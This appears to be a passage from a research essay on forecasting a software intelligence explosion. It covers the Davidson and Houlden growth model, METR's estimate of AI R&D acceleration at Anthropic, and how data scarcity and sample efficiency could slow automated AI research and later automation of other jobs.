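Five AI researchers gave answers that imply an initial speed-up by a factor of 10 when asked about it directly, and 28 when asked about each source of progress separately. Another survey asked how much less researchers would achieve with a tenth of the compute, and the answers imply a factor of 21. Davidson and Houlden's own equations give 15, because replacing each researcher with 30 copies multiplies the pace by 30^0.3 = 2.8, and making each copy think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5 = 5.5. They chose a lower central estimate, partly because less capable AI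 will already have made some of the easy improvements.

To allow for uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden drew values at random from these ranges many times and calculated the result each time. The probability that software alone would produce at least three years of AI progress within one year was about 60 percent, and the probability of at least ten years was about 20 percent. For the same amounts of progress within four months, the probabilities were about 40 and 10 percent. A "year of progress" here means a year at the recent overall rate, which includes gains from more hardware. They assume that software produced half of that progress, so three years of overall progress in one year requires six years' worth of software gains.

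They describe this as a rough calculation and do not trust the exact numbers. They assume that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe, and that the company gets no new chips, although new chips would speed up progress.

### Where each efficiency enters

The model's measure of software is the number of AI copies that can run in parallel, so a gain in runtime efficiency raises it directly. A gain in training efficiency has to be converted into an equivalent number of copies, and the result depends on whether the developer trains a more capable AI system or a smaller one.

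If the developer uses a twofold gain in training efficiency to train a more capable model, Forethought estimates that the gain is worth two doublings of software, the same as running four times as many copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 doublings, while studies of how productivity varies between people suggest about 2.5. If the developer instead trains a smaller model with the same ability, a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run it by a factor of 2 to 4. Forethought supports the upper end with OpenAI's finding that runtime efficiency in image recognition doubled every 15 months from 2012 to 2017, and training efficiency every 16 months from 2012 to 2019.

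The table applies these conversions to the lab. The last column shows how much faster research would go with the middle values of λ and α, without accounting for improvements becoming harder to find.

| Tenfold gain in | What the laboratory does with it | Equivalent workers | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime efficiency | Runs more copies | 10 million | 2 times |
| Runtime efficiency | Runs each copy ten times as fast | 1 million, thinking ten times as fast | 3.2 times |
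| Training efficiency | Trains a smaller model of the same ability | 3 to 10 million | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Training efficiency | Trains a more capable model | about 100 million | 4 times |

Training efficiency may therefore be more valuable, but only after a new training run and only if the estimate of what ability is worth is correct. Faster copies may also be harder to get than the table implies, because running a model faster usually takes more chip time per token.

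The same conversion affects the model's starting speed. Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. Davidson and Houlden reduce this to six months to include improvements after pretraining, then to three because they count each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software. If ASARA makes software progress eight times as fast, the first software doubling takes about 11 days.

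It also affects r. The estimate of r starts from Epoch AI's figure for image recognition, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting figure, training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Count each doubling of training efficiency as two of software | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
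| Allow for compute for experiments no longer growing | 3 |
| Allow for the scale of hardware no longer growing | 1.7 |
| Allow for progress towards the limit before ASARA arrives | 1.2 |

If a doubling of training efficiency were worth only one doubling of software, the same steps would give an r of 0.6, and progress would slow from the start. At 1.7 doublings, the figure from machine-learning experiments, r would be almost exactly 1, and at 2.5 it would be 1.5. Whether a forecaster predicts an explosion can thus depend on how they translate training efficiency into runtime terms.

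Davidson and Houlden check this by estimating r from runtime gains alone. They start again from 1.4 and reduce it to about 1, because a gain in training efficiency may produce only half as many doublings of runtime efficiency. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to include methods such as distillation, removing unneeded parameters and storing the rest at lower precision. By this estimate, an explosion could happen even if AI systems became more numerous but no smarter.

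But this check leaves out the adjustments for fixed hardware. In the main estimate, the adjustments for experiments and for the scale of hardware reduce r from 4 to 1.7. The same proportional reduction would lower the runtime estimate from between 1 and 2 to between 0.4 and 0.8. That reduction may be too large for runtime gains, since developers can test many of them on an existing model without a large training run. Still, runtime efficiency alone supports an explosion less strongly than the unadjusted range implies.

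Real gains would be a mixture of more copies, faster thinking and greater capability. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a million times as much effective compute could provide 1,000 times as many copies, each much more capable and thinking four times as fast. Forethought uses this estimate to illustrate six years of progress, which would turn 30,000 expert-level AIs thinking at 30 times human speed into 30 million superhuman ones thinking at 120 times human speed.

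### What the limit changes

Training efficiency can improve by an estimated 6 to 16 OOMs before it reaches its limit. Davidson and Houlden convert this to 6 to 16 years of progress because effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. They assume that software doubles four times a year and produces half of overall progress, so a year of overall progress equals eight doublings of software. The middle estimate of 11 years is therefore 88 doublings.

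The next table shows what the equations give when one input changes and the others keep their middle values.

| Inputs | Doublings after 3 months | Doublings after 1 year | Years of progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at middle values | 9 | 36 | 4.4 |
| Limit 6 OOMs away | 9 | 27 | 3.4 |
| Limit 16 OOMs away | 9 | 42 | 5.2 |
| Initial speed-up of 2 | 2 | 9 | 1.1 |
| Initial speed-up of 32 | 36 | 53 | 6.7 |
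| r of 0.4 | 4 | 7 | 0.9 |
| r of 3.6 | 86 | 88 | 11 |

Moving the limit from 6 to 16 OOMs away makes almost no difference in the first three months, when the initial speed-up and r determine the pace of progress. The limit matters more later, because it determines how long r stays above 1. It also caps total progress at 48 doublings if it is 6 OOMs away and 128 if it is 16. Ten years of progress would take 80 doublings, so it requires a limit at least 10 OOMs away.

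Mistaking the data gap for the training gap, and so moving the limit by several OOMs, will therefore greatly change a forecast of where the explosion ends but have little effect on the forecast of how it begins. An error in converting training efficiency to runtime efficiency matters more for the early months, because it changes r.

The limit does have one indirect effect on the start. The last adjustment to r assumes that software is about 10 OOMs from its limit and will get 3 OOMs closer before ASARA arrives. If the limit were only 6 OOMs away, the same step would reduce r from 1.7 to 0.85, not 1.2. The random draws for r and the limit are independent, so they don't reflect this link.

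The equations stop being realistic in the row for an r of 3.6, where the shortest doubling time is about 19 minutes. They set no minimum time for an experiment, but even an enormous number of researchers would have to wait for one result before deciding what to try next.

### The time needed to retrain

Software progress this fast may be possible even if training a new model takes months. If software doubles every 11 days and a laboratory needs 116 days to train a model from scratch, its software will have doubled about ten times before it finishes a new model that uses the first of those improvements. But the laboratory could use improvements that don't require training from scratch, such as better tools and instructions for existing models, or shorter rounds of additional training. Forethought also expects developers to choose shorter training runs during an explosion, since a model that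 took months to train would be out of date when it was finished.

Davidson and Houlden test the effect in a variant of their model. Each time software progress becomes twice as fast, training must take half as long, and the developer uses one doubling of software to shorten it. If software would otherwise have to double five times before progress became twice as fast, it now has to double six times.

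Accounting for retraining makes surprisingly little difference. The probability of three years of progress in one year is 57 percent with retraining and 56 percent without it, and for ten years of progress the figures are 19 and 17 percent. One reason is that acceleration is already slow at the middle values of r and p, 1.2 and 0.3. Software has to double 20 times before progress becomes twice as fast, so needing 21 doublings hardly matters, and r will have fallen below 1 by then anyway. Retraining also makes progress slow down more gradually, because longer training runs become practical again as the pace falls, which may explain why the probabilities are slightly higher.

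The variant changes only how the pace develops after the start. Davidson and Houlden say their estimate of the initial speed already allows for training time, but they give no separate figure for it. A laboratory with a 116-day training run would probably have to start with gains in runtime efficiency and post-training, and get the larger benefits of better pretraining later.

### Running out of compute for experiments

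Fixed hardware also limits experiments. At full capacity, the laboratory can perform 8.6e25 FLOP a day, which is 8.6e22 for each of 1,000 human researchers but only 8.6e19 for each of a million AI researchers. A tenfold gain in runtime efficiency makes the shortage worse, because ten million AI researchers then share the same compute. If training efficiency improves tenfold instead, each experiment needs a tenth as much compute to produce a model of the same ability, which eases the shortage.

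Better researchers could also get more out of each experiment. Forethought suggests that AIs would find bugs before running anything, choose more promising ideas and stop a test as soon as the answer was clear. They might also rely on small tests. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. A test using a thousandth of the compute of a 1e28 FLOP model would take 1e25 FLOP, or nearly three hours on all of the laboratory's computers.

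Small tests work less well for finding new methods than for predicting the results of familiar ones. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Reinforcement learning on reasoning might have looked useless on a model as small as GPT-2.

The growth model accounts for experiments through α, the weight it gives to labour. If experiments mattered twice as much as labour, α would be a third instead of a half, and r would fall from 1.2 to 0.8 with λ and β unchanged. The model also assumes that more labour can always partly make up for a lack of experiments. If it can't, adding researchers would eventually achieve nothing, whatever the value of r.

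### Gains that depend on growing hardware

A separate objection rests on a finding by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues that most past gains in training efficiency came from two changes whose benefits grew with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies their results to fixed hardware. Their estimates imply that, with the actual growth in compute, training efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling every 7 months. With compute held at 1e18 FLOP, the gain is only 155-fold, a doubling every 13 months, and most of it came from the change from LSTMs to transformers.

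The same research effort would then have produced about half as many doublings, which would halve r. But Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate of 1.2 already includes a very similar adjustment. To account for the scale of hardware, they multiply r by 9/16, based on two estimates of how quickly training efficiency improved in image recognition. The new figures imply multiplying by 7/13, which is almost the same. Halving 1.2 would give 0.6, which implies that progress would fizzle, but it would count the same effect twice.

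The adjustment could still be too small. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues treat mixtures of experts as a twofold gain at every scale, but Forethought cites two later studies, one estimating a 7-fold gain at 1e22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 1e20 FLOP, and in both the gain grows with scale. Since r starts at only 1.2, reducing it by a further sixth would bring it down to 1.

Scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. If each increase in training scale makes some algorithms work for the first time, researchers with 1e28 FLOP runs would have barely begun to explore what works at that size. If an explosion started after a rapid increase in hardware, researchers might therefore find many new improvements, even without more chips. We can infer little about how many from past progress at 1e18 FLOP.

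The objection applies mainly to training efficiency. Storing parameters more compactly doesn't depend on ever larger training runs, although distillation eventually needs a better teacher model. Epoch AI adds that progress from better data may depend less on scale, in which case AI could keep improving by creating better training data.

### How little the data can settle

The estimates of r are too uncertain to show whether it is above 1. Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought lists central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard kind of optimisation problem) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. An estimate of 1.6 for reinforcement learning isn't directly comparable with the others because it measures savings in the experience the learner needs rather than in compute.

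These estimates all need a measure of research effort, usually the number of people working in a field. Using that number ignores ideas borrowed from other fields and assumes that the average researcher in one year is equal to the average researcher in another. Software progress is also hard to measure. If software improves tenfold a year rather than threefold, r roughly doubles for the same estimate of research effort.

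Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks that faster progress makes an explosion more likely but that the dependence on growing compute makes it less likely. Ho leans against an explosion, but gives about a 15 percent chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. In Forethought's units, that is 40 doublings, slightly more than the 36 the growth model gives at its middle values. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how likely such a year is. A company could help settle it with an experiment, such as giving similar research teams different amounts of compute and comparing what they discover.

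### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main measure was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but called this judgement very uncertain.

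Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, which points to software in the broad sense. If software used to produce half of progress, as Forethought assumes, and the contribution from compute has not changed, software progress must be three times as fast for overall progress to double. For overall progress to be 1.4 times as fast, the all-developer figure, software progress must be 1.8 times as fast. The threefold figure is already within Forethought's range of 2 to 32 for the speed-up from ASARA, although Anthropic's AI assists its researchers rather than replacing them all.

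This could mean that full automation will produce a larger speed-up than the middle estimate of 8, or that AI is making the easy improvements early, leaving fewer for ASARA. Forethought has a variant in which the speed-up builds gradually over five years. In it, the probability of three years of progress in one year is 59 percent, about the same as before, while the probability of ten years rises to 32 percent. Part of that rise comes from starting with today's less advanced software, which makes the initial value of r higher and the limit more distant.

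METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, according to Lorica. But Anthropic's result doesn't estimate r for fixed hardware, because the company's computing power was still growing. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers.

The benchmark index also doesn't separate training efficiency from runtime efficiency. A higher score may come from a model that learned more from the same training compute, or from one that thinks for longer on each task. Separating the two would require tracking, over time, both the training compute and the runtime compute needed to reach a fixed score. The difference affects how many AI researchers a company can run. If our laboratory's next model did better work only by using ten times as much compute per task, the laboratory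 could run 100,000 workers instead of a million.

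## What sample efficiency does to a software intelligence explosion

The laboratory with 1e21 FLOP/s gains no workers when its AI becomes more sample-efficient. A model that learned from a tenth as much text needs the same computation to run, so the laboratory can still run the equivalent of a million experts. Training still takes 116 days if the new method does ten times as much computation on each token.

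Better sample efficiency widens the range of things an AI can learn. If people have recorded only 1,000 hours of a certain kind of work, an AI that needs 100 hours of examples can learn it, but one that needs 100,000 hours can't, however many chips it trains on, unless it can produce the missing data some other way. An intelligence explosion inside a data centre might therefore create millions of excellent AI researchers that are poor at most other jobs. It might also stall if AI research depends on scarce data.

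Tom Davidson examined both possibilities in Forethought's September 2026 article on data bottlenecks. He concluded that a lack of data would slow the explosion but wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

### Three phases and three kinds of shortage

Davidson expects AI progress to go through three phases. In the scaling phase, developers keep enlarging today's systems until AI matches people at AI research. In the software intelligence explosion that follows, AI gets rapidly better at AI research but perhaps improves more slowly at unrelated work. In the deployment phase, AI learns thousands of other jobs from data about each one.

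Developers can run short of data in different ways:

- **Quantity:** they need more of what they already have, such as programming exercises of the same difficulty.
- **Quality:** they need better demonstrations of the same skills, such as an expert's step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems.
- **Coverage:** they have no data on a skill at all. A developer may have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built them.

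Davidson thinks data could significantly delay the scaling phase, though the article doesn't study that phase closely. Code is plentiful, but few records show how researchers decide which ideas are worth testing. If reinforcement learning continues to teach models mainly the tasks they practise, companies may have to build practice tasks for most parts of a researcher's job.

Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is more optimistic about this phase. In an August 2026 debate with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ryan Greenblatt*), he argued that much of AI research is easy to check. A company can have its AI train small models on eight H100s and reward it for reaching a target faster. The company can also plant a subtle bug in training code and reward the AI for finding it.

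Greenblatt thinks the hardest skill to train will be making decisions about very large experiments, because a company gets only a few tries. Our laboratory could fit three full-size training runs into a year, and running more copies of the AI would not increase that number. Sample efficiency matters a lot here, since even a million AI researchers would be little help if each needed thousands of results to learn from and had only three. Greenblatt expects practice on small experiments to transfer to large ones, and notes that companies can train smaller models to get more tries.

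### Whether the explosion needs more data

Davidson expects the quantity of data to be sufficient during a software intelligence explosion. Forecasts of an explosion extrapolate gains in efficiency, which Davidson describes as getting the same abilities from less compute and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same text in every experiment.

But a gain in training compute efficiency reduces the need for data only if the model learns more from each token. A method that only reduces the compute needed to process each token, such as a mixture of experts, leaves the developer with spare compute, and by Chinchilla's rule the best use of it is a larger model and more text. After a tenfold gain of this kind, the ideal amount of text is 3.2 times as large, which for the hypothetical model means 1.3e14 tokens instead of 4e13. A developer who doesn't have the extra text can repeat the existing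 text or use more of the compute for a larger model, but will lose part of the gain.

Davidson's argument is therefore strong only if much of software progress comes from models learning more from each token. Davidson is unsure how much language models' sample efficiency in training has improved.

### New techniques without textbooks

Davidson dates the start of the explosion from parity, the point at which a company's AIs alone would make about as much research progress as its people alone. The AIs would be far more numerous, faster and better read than the people, but worse at learning from a few examples, so people would still do the work for which data are scarcest. Davidson guesses that AIs and people together might supply ten times as much research labour as people alone, which would make software progress about three times as fast and overall AI progress about twice as fast. METR estimated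 a twofold speed-up at Anthropic in October 2026, so either Anthropic was already close to parity or Davidson's guess is too low.

The AIs' knowledge of their own field would come from people. Current models learned about the transformer far more from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs than from the paper that introduced it. If AI replaces the transformer with something better, nobody will have written that kind of material about the replacement. AI could then be worse than people at using the techniques it invented, even if it matched them at the ones it inherited. Davidson calls this disadvantage the paradigm tax. Inventing an idea doesn't mean fully understanding it. In physics, for example, people understand general relativity far better now than Einstein did in 1917.

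An AI that discovers a technique can pass it on to the next model by adding text about it to the training data. A good human researcher could learn the technique from one paper, but a model with poor sample efficiency needs to see it explained and used in many settings, so the AI would have to write those examples as well as the paper.

The writing itself wouldn't take long. Suppose the next model needs a million articles of 1,000 tokens each. If our laboratory's AI generates 10 tokens a second, each token takes 1e14 FLOP, so the billion tokens take 1e23 FLOP, which the laboratory could do in 100 seconds. If the AI spent 1,000 tokens on reasoning and checking for each token it kept, the job would take 28 hours, and repeating it for 100 new techniques would take nearly four months.

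Finding enough worth writing about would be harder. The human articles on transformers record years of people trying things, making mistakes and reporting what worked. A million articles based on one week of experiments would mostly repeat one another. Davidson adds that models trained only on synthetic text often do worse than models trained partly on human writing.

A laboratory could avoid the tax by ignoring promising techniques that its AI doesn't understand well, but it would lose their benefits. Otherwise, it has to improve the way its AI learns. Davidson expects the tax to disappear once AI can master new ideas without a large body of human text. AI would then have the advantage with brand-new techniques, because no person would have years of experience with them and thousands of copies of an AI could practise them at once.

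### Data better than any expert's

Data quality could cause another delay. Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily get from experts or their existing work. To go beyond it, AI has to create its own examples by thinking about a problem for a long time. Developers can then train a new model to produce the improved answer immediately. If the new model also thinks for a long time, it can produce an even better answer.

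AlphaZero improved in roughly this way. It searched through possible continuations to find a better move than its network would have chosen without searching, and the network learned to choose that move. But research often has no test like the rules of chess and Go, which determine who has won. People can help by setting tasks that they can't solve but whose solutions they can check, as some experts already do.

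Davidson leans towards expecting a one-off slowdown when AI passes the human ceiling, because extracting what experts know is quite different from creating something better. Davidson also considers that data may get gradually harder to improve as they approach the ceiling. Past progress would then already include this growing difficulty, and progress above the ceiling would be faster than the trend suggests.

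### When a delay would stop acceleration

Davidson argues that neither the paradigm tax nor the human ceiling would stop progress from accelerating, because each makes every step harder by about the same factor. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If both steps take 50% longer, they last six months and one and a half months, so the second is still four times as fast as the first.

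This is correct if the delay is a constant factor. Without the delay, each of the four steps in the next table would take half as long as the one before.

| Delay | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Each step takes half as long again | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 11.25 |
| Each step takes one extra month | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 11.5 |
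| The factor starts at 1.5 and doubles at each step | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

The two middle rows have almost the same total, but with the proportional delay, any number of further steps would fit into the next three weeks or so. Every step takes at least a month if the delay is fixed. Collecting data from the outside world and waiting for large experiments are closer to fixed delays, though better planning could shorten them.

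A growing delay would slow progress more than a constant one. In the table, the delay has to double at each step to cancel the acceleration, but the acceleration in Forethought's growth model is much weaker. At the model's middle values, software grows only 3.5 percent faster after each doubling, so progress wouldn't accelerate if the delay also grew by 3.5 percent per doubling. At that rate, the delay would only double over 20 doublings of software.

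The delay could grow because each new technique takes AI research further from anything people have written about. Checking the data could also get harder as the work moves beyond what people understand, and mistakes could build up from one model to the next. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* says that one condition for an intelligence explosion is that the process keeps going without losing efficiency to friction. But the delay could also shrink, because AI should get better at learning as the explosion goes on. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

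Davidson expects both slowdowns to be fairly minor and would be surprised if they made the explosion take more than twice as long, though this is a judgement rather than a calculated result. If the explosion did take twice as long, the first year's gains in the middle case of the growth model would fall from 4.4 years' worth of progress to about 2.4.

A reader commenting on the Forethought article suggested that an explosion might be impossible until AI is about as sample-efficient as people. Researchers need taste, a sense of which ideas are worth testing, and in a fast-changing field they have to update it from a small number of new results. If the reader is right, the explosion can't be what brings AI to human-level sample efficiency.

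Davidson's article contains a partial answer. AI could make up for weak judgement by testing everything and thinking for much longer, while people kept making the decisions for which data are scarce. But testing everything uses a lot of compute, the supply of which is fixed during the explosion, and people can't decide much faster than they do now. The reader's suggestion is hard to dismiss, and is a better reason to doubt the explosion than either of the delays.

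### Whether a poor learner can invent a better one

Patel had raised a similar problem in June, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Patel writes that AI companies hope to automate jobs that they can't cover with training examples, even though he thinks most recent progress has come from data. They plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. But those researchers would lack sample efficiency themselves. Patel left open whether they could succeed.

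Patel (2025) had already argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the companies' great effort to train particular skills into their models would make little sense if AI that learns like a person were close.

A reader of Patel's June essay called the companies' plan circular. Another reader replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that an inefficient system can find an efficient method, but the search will take a lot of resources. The reply seems right, since evolution gains much less information from each trial than a person does and still produced the brain. But a laboratory has to search with a fixed number of chips and without the hundreds of millions of years that evolution had.

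Recent models offer some evidence about how far AI can get. The AI company Prime Intellect had models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do research without internet access. None of them produced a fundamentally new method, and the best results combined ingredients similar to published ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. People were making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, but a new way of learning may depend on those decisions. Stronger models have since replaced the ones in both reports.

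In their August debate, Patel and Greenblatt disagreed about what "progress from data" means. Patel argued that AI became good at programming because experts wrote solutions and built practice tasks, and asked how AI would replace the experts' judgement. Greenblatt answered that practice tasks had improved mainly because researchers had learned which ones to build and had used AI to help build them. Greenblatt thinks AI would be only slightly worse at AI research without the last two doublings of expert data.

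Greenblatt also estimated that companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel replied that oil is only 1.5 percent of the economy, but the economy would still stop without it. The share of spending therefore can't settle the question. Greenblatt proposed a better test: training one model with the latest methods and very little expert data, and another with 2024's methods and a lot of expert data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also calls for experiments that isolate the role of data in software gains.

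If better data come mostly from research, automating research should make data improve faster. Patel and Han accept this possibility in their Dwarkesh Podcast study of data and training recipes. Researchers can improve a text collection by training small models on different versions of it and comparing the results, and AI could do the same. After the debate, Patel wrote that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that six years of progress in one year was plausible.

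### From AI research to other work

An AI that had become superhuman at AI research would still know little about how people do most jobs. Davidson argues that its learning algorithm would carry over to those jobs, though its existing skills probably wouldn't. For example, the algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. Researchers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and controlling robots. Human learning evolved among hunters on the savannah, and people now use it to study string theory.

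AI companies could also test whether learning methods transfer to new kinds of task, a test that was never part of evolution. They could develop a method on mathematics and programming, try it on a video game, specialist accounting software and an old government computer system, and keep it only if it worked on all of them. Davidson argues that a method that succeeds on such different digital tasks will probably work in the physical world too.

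These examples are all successes, so they may make transfer look easier than it is. AlphaZero was built for games in which both players can see the whole board, and it doesn't work for poker. It also had the exact rules of each game, and nobody has exact rules for managing a factory. Human learning is stronger evidence for transfer, but AI researchers have yet to find the algorithm behind it.

Davidson sees four routes to learning from as little data as a person needs:

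- **Training from scratch:** AI finds better algorithms for training a network. Davidson is unsure that this alone would be enough.
- **Learning in context:** a model learns on the job without changing its parameters. Davidson thinks it would need to store its thoughts as internal states instead of words.
- **Synthetic data:** AI turns a small amount of real experience into a lot of practice material, or practises in a simulation of the job.
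- **New paradigms:** AI searches for something quite different from today's deep learning.

Learning in context has the best record so far. In the Dwarkesh Podcast debate, Greenblatt estimates that a leading model can understand a large codebase in an hour about as well as a person does after a few weeks. Models from a year or two earlier understood only about as much as a person does after a day. But understanding levels off, and current models can't match someone who has worked on the code for two years. Greenblatt expects a much better version of this ability to let an AI learn engineering at the chipmaker TSMC on the job. Patel doubts that general ability would be enough, since very clever people are often ineffective in fields they don't know.

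In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, argues that sample efficiency would not solve the problem, because the relevant data don't exist for most work and even a thousandfold improvement would not help without them. Programming is unusual because the internet contains so much actual code. For other jobs it mostly contains descriptions and advice, and training on those is like trying to learn chess from commentary without ever seeing a game. Some data can't exist in advance. For example, nobody knows which product customers will choose until it is on sale.

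Reed also doubts that researchers inside a data centre could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one. Automatic tests can mislead them. On SWE-bench, a popular set of programming tasks, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions the automatic graders accept.

This is a strong argument against the idea that an AI could leave the data centre already able to do everything. It is weaker against the proposal from Davidson, who includes some testing on real tasks and expects AI to collect data about each job afterwards. The remaining disagreement is about how much data the AI would need and how long it would take to collect.

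### Recording people at work

Davidson suggests having 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras. Four months of recordings would give AI more than 300 years of experience in that job. The next table shows how inefficient a learner could be and still match someone with ten years in the job. Here, the data gap is the amount of job experience the AI needs divided by the amount a person needs.

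| People recorded for four months | Years of experience | Largest data gap that would allow a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/30 |
| 100 | 33 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 333 | 33 |
| 30,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 333,000 | 33,000 |

With a data gap of 1,000, AI could learn a job from 30,000 people, but not from Davidson's 1,000. To learn a job that only 100 people in the world do, AI would need to be nearly as sample-efficient as they are. If only one person does the job, AI would have to learn by following that person, as an apprentice does, and Davidson agrees that this would be slower.

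Many short recordings also aren't the same as one long career. A thousand people will meet plenty of rare problems in four months, but nobody will see how a five-year project turns out. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed considers an even bigger effort, in which every TSMC employee wears a camera, describes the work aloud and answers the AI's questions. Reed expects the first attempt to fail, because people would still have to learn how to use this kind of data. Many small difficulties like this could add several years to the process.

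Companies may also refuse to share their data because it often gives them an advantage over competitors. Davidson replies that an AI company could offer more than the advantage is worth, or train a separate AI that works only for the company that supplied the data. Even so, a deal may fail when several companies each hold part of the relevant data. In Davidson's example, three companies earn $1 a year each. If they all sold their data, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, of which the third company would capture $4. An equal share of $9 is $3, so each company would earn more by keeping its data while the other two sold theirs.

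Davidson still expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, because once one company adopts it, its competitors will find it hard not to. This prediction is the least certain part of the forecast, since it depends on contracts, regulators and employees as well as on AI.

### Common jobs and rare jobs

AI can automate a great deal of work even if it learns inefficiently. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person who has to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. One career could never repay the cost of educating that person, but an AI company can spread the cost of training over every copy of its model.

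Whether a job is worth automating depends on how many people do it. Suppose the data AI needs to learn a job costs $200 million, enough to pay 1,000 experts $200,000 each for a year. That is $200 per worker if a million people do the job, but $2 million per worker if only 100 do, and few employers would pay that much to replace someone. Companies can therefore automate common tasks with today's methods, while people keep doing rare and fast-changing work for longer.

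Many ordinary jobs contain some of both. Patel thinks software engineers face unfamiliar problems every day, and would bet that demand for these engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. A reader named Nathan objected on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that focusing on AI's weaknesses is a mistake when its existing strengths are enough to transform the economy. Patel agreed that companies should keep scaling what works, but replied that if AI is this useful without human-like learning, AI with it would be "far scarier and wilder".

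Better sample efficiency would change which jobs are worth automating. If AI needed a tenth as much data, the cost of automating the job with 100 workers would fall from $2 million to $200,000 per worker, perhaps little more than a year's pay.
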